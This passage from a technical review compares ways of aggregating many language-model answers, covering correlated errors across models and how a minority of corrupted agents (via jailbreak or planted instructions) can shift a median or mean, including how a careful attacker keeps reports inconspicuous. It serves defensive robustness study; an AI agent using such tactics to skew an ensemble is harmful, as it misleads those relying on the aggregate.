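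As the number of draws grows, their median generally converges on the median of the model's answer distribution, and their geometric mean converges on that distribution's geometric mean. The median does better than the geometric mean on a question when the model's median answer is nearer the truth. This happens when most draws are close to the truth and the rest stray in one direction, as when a sound method occasionally fails because of an arithmetic or unit error. The median does worse when the typical draw is wrong and a minority is right, for instance when most draws omit a factor that a few include.

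The median can improve on the mean by only a limited amount, because the two differ by at most one standard deviation in any distribution. If ρ is 0.906, the geometric mean of unlimited draws lowers the root-mean-square error of a single agent by at most 5%. The median could lower it by at most about 35%, and only if the answers to nearly every question were skewed as far as possible in the direction that brings the median closer to the true value.

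Fortuna and Bertalanič repeated their team-level analyses using the median of the logarithms. The table shows how much of this potential the models realised, giving the error reduction from thirty agents first for the middle-ranked model and then for the model that gained most.

| Question set | Geometric mean: middle model / largest gain | Median: middle model / largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| realFP, main experiment | 1.7% / 5.4% | 1.0% / 5.6% |
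| realFP, repeated with one prompt | 1.7% / 6.0% | 1.1% / 5.8% |
| Science Olympiad | 1.0% / 5.7% | 1.4% / 10.1% |
| 15 container questions | 2.1% / 21.7% | 1.1% / 35.5% |

On realFP the median did slightly worse than the geometric mean for the middle model, so skew did not help on balance. Often it could not help because the agents gave the same answer. For five of the 15 models, at least three members of a five-agent team gave the identical number on half or more of the questions. The largest gains under the median, 10.1% and 35.5%, suggest that a few models do produce answers skewed in a way that helps. The temperature experiment also supports this. Under the median, raising the temperature to 1.0 lowered the team's error by 0.026 OOM, about 1%, and this time the confidence interval excluded zero.

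The 74% to 79% figure has no equivalent for the median. If thirty agents give almost the same wrong answer and each error receives a random sign, the mean of the errors is close to zero, but the median is usually close to the full error, either positive or negative. The researchers therefore report only the actual reductions for the median.

Solved questions of the same kind can show whether the median or the geometric mean suits a model better. A builder can draw thirty or more answers to each question, compute both, and count the questions on which each is closer to the truth. The answers to a new question cannot show which is better, because a split of 100 in 70% of draws and 1000 in 30% looks the same whichever answer is true.

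### Large gains on guesstimation

Chuang and colleagues report much larger benefits from repeated sampling. They drew 30 answers per question from each of ten models at temperature 1 and compared four ways of choosing a final answer: the median, the mean, the most common answer, and a single answer generated at temperature 0. They measured error as the distance from the true value divided by the true value, so an error of 1 can mean an estimate of twice the truth or zero. The 15 container questions had answers between 13 and 382.

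| Model and question set | Median of 30 | Mean of 30 | Most common of 30 | One answer at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, containers | 26.60 | 10,004.69 | 1,154.61 | 1,593.00 |
| Llama 2 70B, containers | 0.49 | 4,555.78 | 1.40 | 29.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, containers | 0.49 | 3.12 | 1.07 | 6.55 |
| GPT-4, containers | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4, 2024 statistics | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
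| GPT-4, election results by state | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The largest gains from aggregation came from the weaker models. Asked how many marbles fill a one-cup measure, Mixtral 8x7B gave 30 different answers between 0 and 73,384. The highest came from an agent that put the cup's volume at 3,844 cubic inches, more than 200 times too large. The median was 81 and the true count was 62. On a question about Tesla's quarterly revenue, 9 of Mistral 7B's 30 answers were 0, on the grounds that the model could not know the figure. Zero was the most common answer, so the vote failed, but the answer closest to the median was $25.7 billion, compared with a true figure of $21.3 billion. The median works best in cases like these, where the central answer is reasonable but some others are far off. GPT-4, the most capable of the ten models, made such errors less often, and the median of its 30 answers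 was hardly better than its single answer at temperature 0.

The choice of measure also magnifies the gains. An estimate of 73,384 for a true value of 62 has an error of about 1,180 on this measure, so a single breakdown can outweigh every other answer. On a logarithmic scale the same estimate is about 3 OOM too high. Chuang and colleagues did not test the geometric mean, which would also have reduced the influence of such answers. (It would have needed a convention for answers of 0.)

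The third question set covers Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 presidential vote in each state. The true answers lie between 0 and 100, and extreme errors are rarer. The plain mean had a lower error than the median for three of the ten models, tied with it for five and had a higher error for two. The paper's significance tests compare the median with the vote and with the temperature-0 answer, but not with the mean.

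To find the cause, Chuang and colleagues correlated the skewness of a model's answers with the median's advantage over the vote. The correlations ranged from −0.52 to +0.64 with no consistent pattern, and they conclude that the median's advantage does not depend on the shape of the distribution. The test cannot support such a broad conclusion, because skewness alone does not predict whether the median helps. A long tail of high answers is harmless if the truth lies near the bulk of the draws but valuable if the truth lies in the tail. The comparison with the vote also does not show how the median performs against the mean, the rule that skew affects most.

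### Repeated forecasts

Repeated sampling brings modest gains for yes/no forecasts, where no single report can dominate. *AIA Forecaster* gives a Brier score of 0.1182 for one run. Combining ten runs lowered it to 0.1140 with the mean, 0.1142 with the trimmed mean and 0.1138 with the median. The choice of rule hardly mattered, and all three improved on a single run by less than 4%. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, averaging N independent runs lowers the expected Brier score by B(1 − 1/N), where B is now the variance between runs on the same question. The reported gain from ten runs implies a B of about 0.0047, so even unlimited runs would lower the score only to about 0.1135. Part of the remaining score reflects chance in the events themselves. For example, a forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70% probability has an expected score of 0.21.

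Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, drew five forecasts from gpt-oss-120b on each of 965 questions about news events. The individual forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.1861, and the median of five scored 0.1788, which is 3.9% lower. For five versions of the model that they had trained further on forecasting, taking the median improved the score by only 1.6% to 2.3%. Individual forecasts from the best of these versions scored 0.1648, 11% lower than those from the original model. Training therefore improved the score almost three times as much as taking the median of the original model's forecasts, which fits the pattern in the Fermi study that changing the model or its prompt does more than repeating it. The paper gives no Brier score for the mean of the five forecasts, so it does not show whether the median was better.

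High agreement between repeated calls does not indicate that the answers are accurate. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance in the forecasts lay between responses and only 4% between repeated calls. The 96% share resembles the ρ of the Fermi study, but it concerns the forecasts and not their errors. It shows that a second call adds little information, but it would be just as high whether the model was consistently right or consistently wrong.

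### Votes over repeated answers

Many systems for mathematics and science questions sample one model repeatedly and return the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) gives a short proof that, as the number of samples grows, the share of each answer approaches the probability that the model gives it, so the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, right or wrong. Bay and Yearick call the resulting limit on accuracy the modal ceiling. They point out that taking more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but the vote cannot identify it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that on hard science problems a vote over 64 samples from a small model is often less accurate than one sample, because the extra samples only reinforce a wrong answer that the model already tends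 to give.

The median of repeated numerical answers has a similar ceiling, set by the model's middle answer instead of its most common one. When errors fall on both sides of the truth, the median can be right even if a vote is wrong. If the truth is 100 and a model answers 10 in 35% of its draws, 100 in 30% and 1000 in 35%, a vote over many samples returns 10 or 1000, but the median returns 100. The median is correct if fewer than half of the draws are too low and fewer than half are too high, which is a weaker requirement than a correct majority. When the errors all lean one way, the median needs at least half of the draws to be right. If 40% of the draws are correct and the other 60% are scattered over many different values, all too high, a vote returns the correct value and the median does not.

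Psychologists have found that averaging several estimates from one person improves accuracy, an effect known as the crowd within, but less than averaging estimates from different people. Some developers imitate this by asking a model for several estimates in one reply. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tests a format with five estimates per reply and notes that these are not separate draws, since the model generates each one with the earlier ones already in the text. Separate calls avoid that dependence, but they still share the model's errors. Aitchison and colleagues therefore argue that a second forecast from the same model adds only a fraction of the information that one from an equally skilled but less similar model would add.

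## Errors shared between different models

A forecast from a less similar model may add more information than a second one from the same model, but mixing models makes the errors only partly independent. The benefit depends on how strongly the errors of different models correlate, and published estimates of that correlation do not all refer to the same quantity.

### The ceiling under equal correlation

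Suppose N models are unbiased and equally accurate, with normally distributed errors of variance σ², and any two models' errors have the same correlation ρ. Each model's error then splits into a common part and a part of its own:

ε_i = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · η_i

U is the same for every model, and η_i belongs to model i alone. All these terms are independent and have variance σ². The squared coefficients add up to 1, so each error has variance σ², and two errors have only U in common, so their covariance is ρσ². Grimbeck (2026), in *Infectious disease forecasting using multi-model ensembles*, uses this split to compare the mean and the median of epidemic models. Like any shared error, the common part passes through both rules unchanged, which gives:

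variance of the mean = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

variance of the median = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)m_N σ²/N

Here m_N is the median's penalty under independent errors, for example 1.35 for three reports. The last term of each formula vanishes as N grows, so both variances tend to ρσ². The ceiling of 1/ρ on the effective number for the mean of copies therefore also applies to different models and to the median. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

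With ρ = 0.77, the mean of three models has a variance of 0.847σ², equivalent to 1.18 independent models. Their median has a variance of 0.873σ², equivalent to 1.15. Even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.30. If the errors are normal, the choice between mean and median makes little difference at this correlation, because the median's variance is only 3% higher, compared with 35% for three independent models.

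### Forecast errors with a common outcome

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. Each model gave the probability of yes on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, and its error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations for the three pairs were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise" and gives their effective number as 1.3, but that is the limit as the number of models grows with the same mean correlation.

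The correlation between two forecasters' errors is a flawed measure because both errors contain the same outcome. Two forecasters who always give a probability of 0.5 have an error of −0.5 on every question that resolves yes and +0.5 on every question that resolves no. Their errors correlate perfectly, although neither ever favors one outcome over the other.

The same happens, to a lesser degree, with independent forecasts. If two programs each answer with a random number between 0 and 1, and half of the questions resolve yes, the outcome has a variance of 1/4. This is also the covariance of the two errors, because the outcome is all the errors share. Each random forecast has a variance of 1/12, so each error has a variance of 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. The correlation is (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75, almost as high as the one Spiro measured. If 30% of the questions resolved yes, it would be 0.72.

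The three models had some skill, since their Brier scores of 0.161 to 0.183 were well below the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get. Skill usually lowers the correlation between models' errors, so these models probably do share something beyond the outcome, but a correlation of 0.77 is not enough to tell how much.

The correlation of forecast-minus-outcome errors still determines how much averaging can improve the Brier score, because that score also includes the outcome. The improvement can be calculated from the scores, biases and correlations that Spiro published. The outcome cancels when one model's error is subtracted from another's, so these figures give the root-mean-square distance between two models' forecasts. It is about 25 percentage points for GPT-4o and Claude and 29 for the other two pairs, which is a lot of disagreement if the models are treated as a single oracle.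 By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the mean of the three forecasts would have a Brier score of about 0.150, against an average of 0.175 for the individual models and 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three. That is a 15% improvement over the individual average, while combining ten runs of one system gained less than 4% in *AIA Forecaster*.

Shared ignorance still explains much of the remaining error. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 on the same questions, so randomness in the events cannot account for most of the models' error. The crowd could, however, follow the news while a question was open. All three models also overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts leaves a bias of 11 points.

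Spiro compares his 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from a 2014 article on human crowds, and calls the models' correlation three to five times higher. He does not say how that article measured error. On evenly split yes/no questions, two people who each answer 0 or 1 by tossing a coin have a correlation of 0.5 on his measure. Independent forecasters could reach 0.2 only by being confident and usually right, for example by answering 0 or 1 and being correct 80% of the time. The human range may therefore describe a different kind of judgement, such as estimates of quantities, and the comparison has no support until someone computes the same measure for people and models on the same questions. It would be better to start by correlating forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no, because the coin-tossers would then score zero.

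### Correlations with the true value removed

The objection also applies to Fermi questions, because the true value is part of both models' errors. Two models that answered "one million" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. The 15 open-weight models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested behaved a little like this. All of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and the median crossover point was about two million.

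When two different models answered the same questions, their average errors on each question had a mean correlation of 0.827. Fortuna and Bertalanič then removed the linear relationship between a model's error and the size of the true value, because two models would share that relationship even if each gave a constant answer to every question. The correlation fell to between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on how they treated questions with extreme answers. Different models therefore err on the same questions and in the same direction for reasons beyond a shared tendency to give middling numbers. Overlapping training text or misleading questions could cause this, while mistakes in the answer key again explain only a small part.

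The accuracy of an ensemble depends on the raw correlation between single answers, and mixing models clearly reduces it. The table gives this correlation for two answers from the same model and for two answers from different models, with the resulting ceiling on the effective number.

| Question set | One model: correlation / ceiling | Different models: correlation / ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| realFP | 0.906 / 1.10 | 0.591 / 1.69 |
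| Science Olympiad | 0.887 / 1.13 | 0.557 / 1.80 |
| 15 container questions | 0.733 / 1.36 | 0.368 / 2.72 |

A large mixture on realFP is thus equivalent to about 1.7 independent agents. This ceiling again excludes overall bias. All 15 models overestimated on average in the main experiment, so the bias of their consensus equalled the average of their biases. If the biases had been independent, combining the 15 models would have reduced the bias by a factor of 3.9.

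### Shared wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions let researchers measure shared errors without the effect of the common outcome, by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this for two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figure for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

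Random picking is a lenient baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two people who both answer wrongly, working independently, would also agree more than a third of the time, and Kim and colleagues have no human comparison. The measure also doesn't convert into a ρ for numerical reports. It does show that wrong answers won't reliably be spread across the options when different models vote.

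More accurate models shared more of their errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong. The figure rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate. Part of this increase could come from mistakes in the answer key, because strong models that give the same correct answer to a wrongly marked question count as sharing an error. If the pattern is real, combining the best available models also means combining the models with the most similar mistakes.

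In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues calculated the difference between each model's rating and a human rating, then correlated these differences between models. The average correlation for pairs of models from different companies was about 0.65. The common-outcome objection applies here too, because every difference contains the same human rating. Even if two models' ratings were unrelated to each other and to the human ratings, their differences would have a correlation of 0.5 if all three sets of ratings were equally spread.

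A recent test of legal knowledge shows how shared errors affect a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly and the weakest 57.7%. A majority vote of all 15 reached 84.3%, or 19 fewer correct answers than the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

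Shared mistakes made the vote less accurate than the weaker models alone can explain. If all 15 models were only as accurate as the weakest, and each made its mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the three wrong options, the most common answer would be right about 96% of the time, but the actual vote was less accurate than that.

### Mixtures against the best single model

The benefit of mixing models depends on what the builder would use otherwise. Fortuna and Bertalanič formed all 4,928 possible combinations of two to five of their 15 models, made a five-agent team from each, and took the geometric mean of the five estimates. They compared each mixed team's error with the average error of five-agent teams that each used only one of its models. The typical mixed team's error was 6.3% lower than this average, and 99.8% of the mixed teams beat it. The gain was about four times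 the gain from replacing one agent with five copies.

The advantage mostly disappeared when each mixture was compared with a team of copies of its most accurate member. Only 4% of the mixtures had a lower error, even before testing for significance. None was significantly better than five copies of gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model in the study, and the mixture that came closest, gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3.6 27B, was significantly worse. The same comparison on the Science Olympiad and container questions also found no mixture that was significantly better.

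In this collection, a mixture's error was much more closely related to its members' accuracy than to their diversity. Among the five-model mixtures, error had a correlation of 0.98 with the members' average error and −0.10 with the average correlation between their errors. But the models differed widely in accuracy, which makes any effect of diversity hard to see. The mixture of the five models with the most similar accuracy had 6.6% lower error than the members' own teams. Its error was also 0.035 OOM lower than that of the best member's team, but the confidence interval ran from 0.117 better to 0.046 worse.

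A builder who does not know which model is best can expect better estimates from mixing models than from picking one blindly. But if one model clearly outperforms the others on similar questions with known answers, using it alone may work better.

### Choosing members that differ

When models have similar skill, which ones are combined can matter more than their individual scores. Aitchison and colleagues gave the same forecasting pipeline and 113 yes/no questions from a spring 2025 Metaculus tournament to five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5, and a version of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained further on forecasting questions. They scored the weighted mean of the forecasts on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100.

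Their measure of diversity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two forecasts of the same question, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each forecast from the midpoint of the two. Two forecasters who always answer 0.5 have a divergence of zero, while two who answer at random have a large one. The calculation does not use outcomes, so the objection to Spiro's measure does not apply. But without outcomes the divergence cannot distinguish useful disagreement from noise, so it needs to be paired with a measure of accuracy.

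GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to Gemini's, while Grok 4 and the retrained model differed more. The researchers scored all 101 ways of allocating five samples to the five models, with at most three samples per model. The best team had two samples from the retrained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. The best team without Grok scored about 1.7 points lower, even though Grok ranked only third when the models forecast alone. Excluding the retrained model lowered the best score by 0.6 points, and excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1.

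The evidence is weaker than these differences suggest. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team and scored it on the same 113 questions, without giving confidence intervals, so the winning team's lead is probably overstated. The best five-sample team also had to use more than one model, because they capped each model at three samples. A separate search without that cap gives better evidence. They varied the weights of three models continuously and found that mixing GPT-5 and Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the retrained model gained about 2.7.

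Douven also found signs that diversity matters. In a regression that assigned weights to his 15 models, the absolute size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.482 with the independence of its errors and −0.075 with its accuracy. With 15 models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.52 to be significant at the 5% level, so the first correlation is suggestive at most. Because the comparison ignored the sign of the weights, a model with a large negative weight would also count as important. Douven measured independence by correlating squared errors, which reduces the common-outcome problem but does not remove it. Two models that always forecast 0.2 both have small squared errors when the outcome is no and large ones when it is yes, so their squared errors are correlated.

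Models from different developers do not reliably make different errors. When two models in Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and 7.6 points more often if they had the same architecture. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, much less than accuracy did. Two Helm models from different companies, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has announced a connection. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

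The same holds for models that grade text. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) found that the three pairs of judges with the most similar scores each combined models from different companies. They also tested whether larger panels of judges come closer to human opinion. Three people had rated each of 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, and the researchers compared both the judges and one held-out person with the average of the other two people. The table converts their results from angles into correlations. They extrapolated the column for unlimited judges from panels of one to five.

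| Rubric | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges | Held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Panels help on all three rubrics, and most of the gain comes from the first few judges. On task quality, which has checkable criteria, two judges match people better than another person does. On the two subjective rubrics, the extrapolated panel agrees with people slightly less than the held-out person does. That gap is only 0.01 to 0.03 and is estimated from five judges, so the evidence that no panel could close it is weaker than the evidence that a ceiling exists. On linguistic acceptability, two judges correlate with each other at 0.36 on average, the same as two people do. A judge and a person correlate at only 0.21, so the judges agree partly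 on something that people do not value.

### What the median does with a different member

The gains in Aitchison and colleagues' study come from weighted means, whereas a median can discard much of what a dissimilar model contributes. Suppose three equally accurate models have unbiased, normal errors, with a correlation of 0.9 between the first two and the third independent of both. Their mean has a variance of 0.53σ², equivalent to averaging 1.9 independent models. Their median has a variance of 0.80σ², equivalent to only 1.25. The two similar models usually give close estimates and the third usually falls outside them, so the median is usually an estimate from the similar pair. If the pair always agreed exactly, the median would always be their shared estimate and the third model would contribute nothing, as happens whenever one model supplies most of the ensemble's members.

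The extra variance from using the median instead of the mean therefore depends on how the correlations are distributed, not only on their average. It was 3% with equal correlations of 0.77 and is 50% in this example, where the average correlation is only 0.3. The median gives the third model little influence, which increases the variance here but protects the aggregate if that model is faulty.

### When a weaker but different model pays

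For the mean, the condition is simple to derive. Let the first model have errors with standard deviation s, and the second have errors k times as large, with correlation r between them. Both are unbiased. Their average has variance s²(1 + k² + 2rk)/4, which is below s² when

k² + 2rk < 3

If the builder can choose the weights, the second model helps whenever rk < 1, because giving it a small enough weight lowers the variance. The table shows how much larger the second model's typical error can be before that model stops helping. The median of two reports is their average, so the middle column also applies to the median.

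| Correlation of errors | Limit with equal weights | Limit with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% larger | none |
| 0.37 | 40% larger | 172% larger |
| 0.59 | 24% larger | 69% larger |
| 0.77 | 13% larger | 30% larger |
| 0.91 | 5% larger | 10% larger |

The earlier condition for adding an eleventh bot assumed independent errors. When errors are correlated, adding a model to an average of N models helps if k² + 2Nrk < 2N + 1, where k and r now compare the new model with the existing average. As N grows, this condition approaches rk < 1. An average is harder to improve than a single model because its error is smaller and already includes much of the error that the new model shares with the other members.

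These limits fit the two main studies. In Aitchison and colleagues' pool, the individual scores were within a few points of one another, so k was close to 1 and adding a less similar model could easily improve the average. In the Fermi study, the five models of similar accuracy had average errors of 2.08 to 2.32 OOM, 23% to 37% more than gpt-oss-20b's. At a typical correlation of 0.59, a model given equal weight can be at most 24% worse, so most of these models were too inaccurate to improve on gpt-oss-20b. This comparison is approximate because the Fermi study reports capped absolute errors, while the limit applies to standard deviations.

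## A minority of corrupted agents

Discounting an agent that differs from the rest protects the aggregate when that agent is *corrupted*, meaning that its report no longer reflects its honest estimate. This can result from a malfunction, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) or instructions planted in its input. A rule withstands corrupted agents better when it takes more of them to make the aggregate useless and when a smaller number can't move it as far.

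### Huber's model and the breakdown point

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the contamination model, which Acharya and colleagues apply to judges, in 1964. As Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, presents it, every report comes from the distribution

F = (1 − e)F₀ + eH

F₀ is the distribution of honest reports, e is the corrupted share, and H, the distribution of corrupted reports, can be any distribution. The corrupted reports may be enormous, identical to one another or only slightly too high. In this model, the honest reports are centred on the truth. Any error the honest agents share would add to every shift calculated below.

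An aggregation rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of reports that can move the aggregate without limit if corrupted. (Loh instead counts the largest number of reports that cannot do so, which is one fewer.) With seven agents, the mean breaks down at one corrupted report, the trimmed mean that drops one report from each end at two, and the median at four. In an ensemble of any size, one corrupted report is enough to break the mean. The trimmed mean breaks down once the corrupted share exceeds the share trimmed from each end, and the median breaks down at half.

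No rule whose output shifts by the same amount as its inputs can have a higher breakdown point than the median. Suppose five of ten agents report numbers near 100 and the other five report numbers near one million. The truth could be 100 with the high half corrupted, or one million with the low half corrupted, and the reports would be the same. Any answer is far from the truth in at least one of these cases, and the attacker can make the gap between the two groups as wide as it likes.

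A high breakdown point does not guarantee accuracy. For example, a rule that always returns 5 never breaks down. The breakdown point also does not measure how far the aggregate moves before it breaks down.

### How far a minority can move the median

As long as fewer than half of the reports are corrupted, the median stays within the range of the honest ones. If it were above the highest honest report, more than half of all reports would lie below it, which is impossible for a median. Corrupted reports can still move it within that range, even to its ends. Suppose four honest agents report 90, 95, 105 and 120, with a median of 100. If three corrupted agents join them and report any numbers above 120, the median becomes 120. The guarantee is weak when the honest reports are widely scattered. Mixtral's thirty answers about marbles in a cup, none of them tampered with, ranged from 0 to 73,384.

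For a large ensemble with normal honest reports of standard deviation σ, the largest possible shift follows in one step. The worst case puts every corrupted report on the same side, say above the median. The median b is then the point with half of all reports below it, and all of those are honest, so

(1 − e)Φ(b/σ) = 1/2, which gives b = σ · Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − e)))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, the normal quantile. If 20% of agents are corrupted, 1/(2 × 0.8) is 0.625, and 62.5% of a normal distribution lies below the point 0.32 standard deviations above its mean.

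The same reasoning gives the other columns of the table. The third column covers an attacker who sees the honest reports and then corrupts the agents whose reports are lowest, which raises the shift to σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + e). The last column covers a trimmed mean that drops the lowest 25% and highest 25% of reports, with agents corrupted at random.

| Corrupted share | Median, random agents | Median, lowest reporters | 25% trimmed mean, random agents |
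|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14σ | 0.25σ | 0.15σ |
| 20% | 0.32σ | 0.52σ | 0.37σ |
| 30% | 0.57σ | 0.84σ | no limit |
| 40% | 0.97σ | 1.28σ | no limit |

When up to 20% of agents are corrupted, the trimmed mean is nearly as safe as the median, and it loses much less precision when all agents are honest. It is the better choice for builders who are confident that the corrupted share will stay well below 25%.

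In small ensembles, the average shift is slightly less than the formula gives. If one of three agents is corrupted and reports a high number, the median is the higher of the two honest reports, which is 0.56σ too high on average. Two corrupted agents out of five raise the median by 0.85σ on average, and three out of seven raise it by 1.03σ.

Adding agents does not reduce the shift if the corrupted share e stays the same. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) calls this error the asymptotic bias and gives its smallest possible size for several kinds of honest data. That size is proportional to e when the honest reports are normal, and to the square root of e when their variance is known only to be finite. Ignoring constant factors, these are 0.04 and 0.2 at 4% corruption. For honest data with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's,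 the trimmed mean achieves the smallest possible order of bias.

The median's error grows slowly even close to the breakdown point. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) shows that with k corrupted reports among N, the median's squared error grows in proportion to σ²(1 + ln(N/(N − 2k))), and that no rule can improve on this rate. With 49 corrupted agents out of 100, the formula for b gives a shift of 2.06σ.

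Loh proves that the median also has the smallest worst-case shift of all rules whose output moves by the same amount as the reports when they all move together. The proof relies on the fact that the same set of reports can fit two different truths. Suppose the reports are distributed symmetrically about b, and fit a truth of 0 if all the corrupted reports are on the high side. By symmetry, they fit a truth of 2b equally well if all the corrupted reports are on the low side. Returning b gives an error of b in both cases, and any other answer gives a larger error in one of them.

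The proof requires the honest distribution to be symmetric with a single peak. *A note on bias robustness of the median* (Chen, 1998) proves that the median loses this optimality when the distribution is not symmetric. Guesses of prices and weights are lopsided, but they may be symmetric on a logarithmic scale, in which case the proof applies to errors measured as ratios. If honest guesses are typically off by a factor of two, 20% corruption can raise the median price by at most 25%, and 40% corruption can almost double it.

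### When the mean moves less

The mean's shift has no limit, but it can still be smaller than the median's. If a share e of the agents all report d too high, the mean rises by e × d, and the median rises by d, up to its limit b. The median therefore moves further than the mean whenever d is less than b/e, which is 1.4σ at 10% corruption, 1.6σ at 20% and 2.4σ at 40%. If a fifth of the agents report one standard deviation too high, the mean rises by 0.2σ and the median by 0.32σ. About one honest report in six is at least that high, so nobody could pick out the corrupted ones by their size. The median protects against corrupted agents that exaggerate greatly, but a careful attacker has no reason to do so.

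Because σ is the spread of the honest reports, corrupted agents can shift the estimate only slightly when the honest agents agree closely, even if the honest agents are wrong. In the Fermi study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, raising the temperature widened the typical spread within a team from 0.10 to 0.44 OOM but hardly changed its accuracy. If the residuals were normal, corrupting a fifth of the agents could raise the median by 8% at the lower temperature and by 38% at the higher one, so the extra randomness would mostly make the median easier to corrupt.

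### Deleting outliers first

Deleting suspicious reports and averaging the rest can fail. Loh warns that outliers are hard to recognise without a robust estimate to begin with, and that several outliers can mask one another. For example, the reports 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 1000 and 1000 have a mean of 357 and a standard deviation of 439. Each 1000 is only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so a filter set at two would delete nothing.

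A filter that deletes reports more than three standard deviations from the mean can never delete anything from an ensemble of ten or fewer. One report among N can lie at most (N − 1)/√N standard deviations from the mean, which is 2.27 for seven reports and first exceeds 3 at eleven. A filter that compares each report's distance from the median with the typical distance would catch both of the 1000s here.

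### Reports on a bounded scale

Corrupted agents can move the mean without limit only if reports are unbounded. On a scale from 0 to 1, m corrupted agents out of N can move it by at most m/N. Suppose seven agents forecast an unlikely event and would honestly report 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20. The mean is 0.11 and the median 0.10. If the two lowest forecasters become corrupted and report 1, the mean rises to 0.38 and the median to 0.15. The median is clearly better here because the event's probability is near one end of the scale, which lets the corrupted agents move the mean a long way.

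The median can be much worse than the mean when honest agents fall into two groups. Suppose four agents report 0.1 and three report 0.9, perhaps because only some of them found a decisive news story. If one agent switches from 0.1 to 0.9, the median moves from 0.1 to 0.9, while the mean moves only from 0.44 to 0.56.

Log-odds are unbounded, so a single extreme report can move their mean much further than it could move a mean of probabilities. If the two corrupted agents in the first example report 0.999999, the log-odds mean of the seven forecasts is 0.93. *Clipping* limits this effect by replacing any report outside a permitted range with the nearest value inside it. With a permitted range of 0.01 to 0.99, the log-odds mean falls to 0.48, which is still far above the median.

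Clipping can also limit a corrupted agent's effect on estimates of quantities, but the effect can still be large if the range is wide. If a builder clips estimates of house prices to between 10,000 and 100 million, the range spans 4 orders of magnitude. One corrupted agent in seven can then still move the geometric mean by up to 4/7 of an order of magnitude, a factor of 3.7.

### Injecting corruption into panels of judges

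Acharya and colleagues tested the mean and two kinds of median on panels of language models that grade text. They ran 13 open-weight models with 4 to 675 billion parameters at temperature 0 on three sets of answers. The first was 1,000 answers from HelpSteer 2, which trained people had scored on five attributes from 0 to 4. The second was 1,000 answers from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had scored on four attributes from 1 to 5. The third, from HelpSteer 3, records which of two answers people preferred. The paper gives the size of this third set as 2,017 in one place and 100 in another.

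The researchers formed four panels of three judges each. They replaced each judge's scores on each answer with corrupted ones at a fixed probability, from 10% to 50%, and measured the root-mean-square error (RMSE) against the reference scores. The table describes the four kinds of corruption and how the geometric median compared with the mean.

| Corruption | Scores the judge appears to give | Geometric median against mean |
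|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 on every attribute | within 0.3 points RMSE |
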